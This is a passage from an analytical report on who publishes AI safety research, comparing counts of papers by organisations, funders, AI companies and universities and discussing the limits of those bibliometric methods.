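To find the organisations behind safety papers in the narrow sense, the Tracker used a program to search each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and chose a primary organisation for each paper, the one that had presumably led the work.

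The MATS fellowship programme is the primary organisation for 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The companies lead when every paper with at least one affiliated author is counted, with Google DeepMind at 107, OpenAI at 74 and Anthropic at 51. Other organisations therefore led about 60% of the papers with Google DeepMind authors.

The order of the top three could easily change under different rules for choosing a paper's primary organisation. A company qualifies only if its own researchers led the paper, while a fellowship programme counts as the host even if only the acknowledgements mention it. The Tracker's creators say they were lenient with organisations other than companies, so they credited some papers to Mila because one of its members was a co-author or mentor.

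Authors thank Open Philanthropy more often than any other charitable funder, in 120 papers compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. These counts do not show how much money a paper received or whether the authors would have written it without the funding. A funder that gives general support to an institute may also be thanked less often than one that pays for a particular project.

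Dedicated organisations and funders account for a shrinking share of the field. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text, or 16%, had a link to one on the list. Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers did, which leaves about 450 of 1,350, or a third, for the years before 2026. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a link, but that is too few papers to mean much.

The creators conclude that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated community. The search covers only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgements, and they estimate that it misses about 10% of affiliations. Such misses are unlikely to explain the drop in 2026, because about 320 papers would need a link to the community to match the earlier share of a third, and the search would have to have missed more than half of them.

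The list could be a bigger source of error. Its compilers chose the organisations by hand and may have missed new ones or groups outside the English-speaking world. For example, a team at a Chinese university that works entirely on alignment counts as unlinked unless its university or funder is on the list. Some of the 804 unlinked papers from 2026 therefore probably come from people who would call themselves safety researchers. Others come from language-model researchers who turned to attacks and defences as the subject grew.

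The creators suggest supporting the field by putting more effort into making existing researchers' work better and more relevant to serious risks, rather than only adding papers and researchers. That advice makes sense if many unlinked papers deal with minor problems. But the data do not compare the quality of linked and unlinked papers, and an outsider's paper could be just as useful.

### What three AI companies publish on safety

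*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Its researchers wanted to know which topics the companies were neglecting, so that other funders could avoid duplicating their work. They included papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse if a company had published them on its website or the first author listed the company as an affiliation. To find more papers, they searched arXiv for titles with safety terms. They then assigned each of the 80 papers to one topic:

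| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Control | 0 |

The first two topics account for 63% of the papers. Better human feedback also makes a chatbot more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to study it. The researchers examined three incentives: commercial benefit, protecting a company's reputation and complying with regulation. They concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without outside support, because companies had published little on them and would probably not gain much more incentive to.

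The collection is incomplete. An earlier version had 61 papers, and correcting an error in the code added 19. In *IAPS*, a forum post about the study, Stein-Perlman (2024) notes that counting papers can miss valuable work in other formats. A commenter who appears to work on interpretability at Google DeepMind wrote that the study missed about half of the company's papers on that topic. He listed three, plus two that would fit a looser definition.

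One of the study's researchers replied that these papers had no search term in the title and that DeepMind's website did not link to them. He declined to add them because making an exception for one company would make the comparison inconsistent. Including all five would raise interpretability's share only from 24% to 28%, so the general pattern would hold. Ranking the three companies by number of papers would be much less reliable, especially because Anthropic labels some short updates as papers while DeepMind publishes similar work as blog posts.

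### Companies compared with universities

Strauss and colleagues used a wider definition of safety research that includes bias, policy and the behaviour of AI products after release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to identify 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington).

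With fractional counting, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Both shares are far above ETO's estimate of about 3% for AI research as a whole, partly because this sample covers only generative AI and a few leading institutions. The companies' slightly higher share also depends on what they choose to publish, since a company that publishes its safety research but keeps its work on new capabilities secret will have a high share even if safety is a small part of its work.

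Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the six universities. The other companies published fewer but received many citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any university. Across all generative AI topics, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22.

Missing data can change these totals substantially. The sample lacks citation data for OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including those citations would raise OpenAI's total for generative AI from 17,709 to over 30,000. Meta's figures are probably also too low, because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from its website.

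Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing models, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect what happens after a model is released. Their keyword search found 67 company papers (4% of the company total) and 217 university papers (6% of the university total) on risks such as misinformation and persuasion or on uses such as medicine and finance.

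The keyword search probably missed many relevant papers. For medicine, it looked for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so a paper on medical diagnosis that used none of these terms would not count. The low figure for universities also weakens the argument that companies are the main problem. In a separate check with two language models, only about 15–35% of papers on testing dealt substantially with systems in use, and the share was similar for companies and universities.

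Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a focus on existential risk for the gap. Companies may prefer not to publicise harm from their products, but a count of papers can't show why researchers chose their topics. Strauss and colleagues also describe an obstacle for university researchers, who can't easily do this research because they rarely have access to the logs that show how people use a company's chatbot.

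### Whether companies' safety share is rising

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tracks the share of safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind over time. Its author used a language model to estimate, from titles alone, the probability that each OpenAI or Anthropic blog post and each DeepMind paper was about safety. He counted those with a rounded probability of 1 as safety research and fitted a curve to each company's results by year. Anthropic's safety share fell clearly, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly.

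The author suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen simply because its product teams started posting more, so the fall does not show that it published less safety research. His estimate for OpenAI is based on only 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year, so one post can move a year's share by 17 percentage points. A post's title is also a poor guide to how much work went into a project.

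All three company studies miss unpublished research, so they could misstate how research is divided among topics as well as how much there is. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that interpretability is relatively safe to publish, while details of defences against misuse could help attackers. If the companies published, for example, 80% of their interpretability papers but only 40% of their robustness papers, the 19 published papers on interpretability would represent about 24 in total, and the 10 on robustness would represent 25.

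Companies may also have become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Delays in indexing recent papers could explain some of the drop, and publication counts alone can't show whether the companies did less safety research or just published less of it.

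### Papers and people

Staff counts give a rough check on whether dedicated organisations could have produced the growth in papers. Estimates based largely on organisations' websites put the technical safety workforce at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025. The non-technical workforce, in areas such as policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500. By comparison, the Tracker's count of safety papers rose more than sevenfold from 2023 to 2025.

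The gap fits the Tracker's finding that much of the growth came from outside the dedicated organisations. It could also mean that safety researchers now write more papers or send more of their work to conferences. The staff estimates leave out many people because they cover only organisations known for safety work. A researcher at one listed university centre thought the centre had about 18 technical staff working on safety, rather than the 10 recorded, and said that many Chinese groups were missing.
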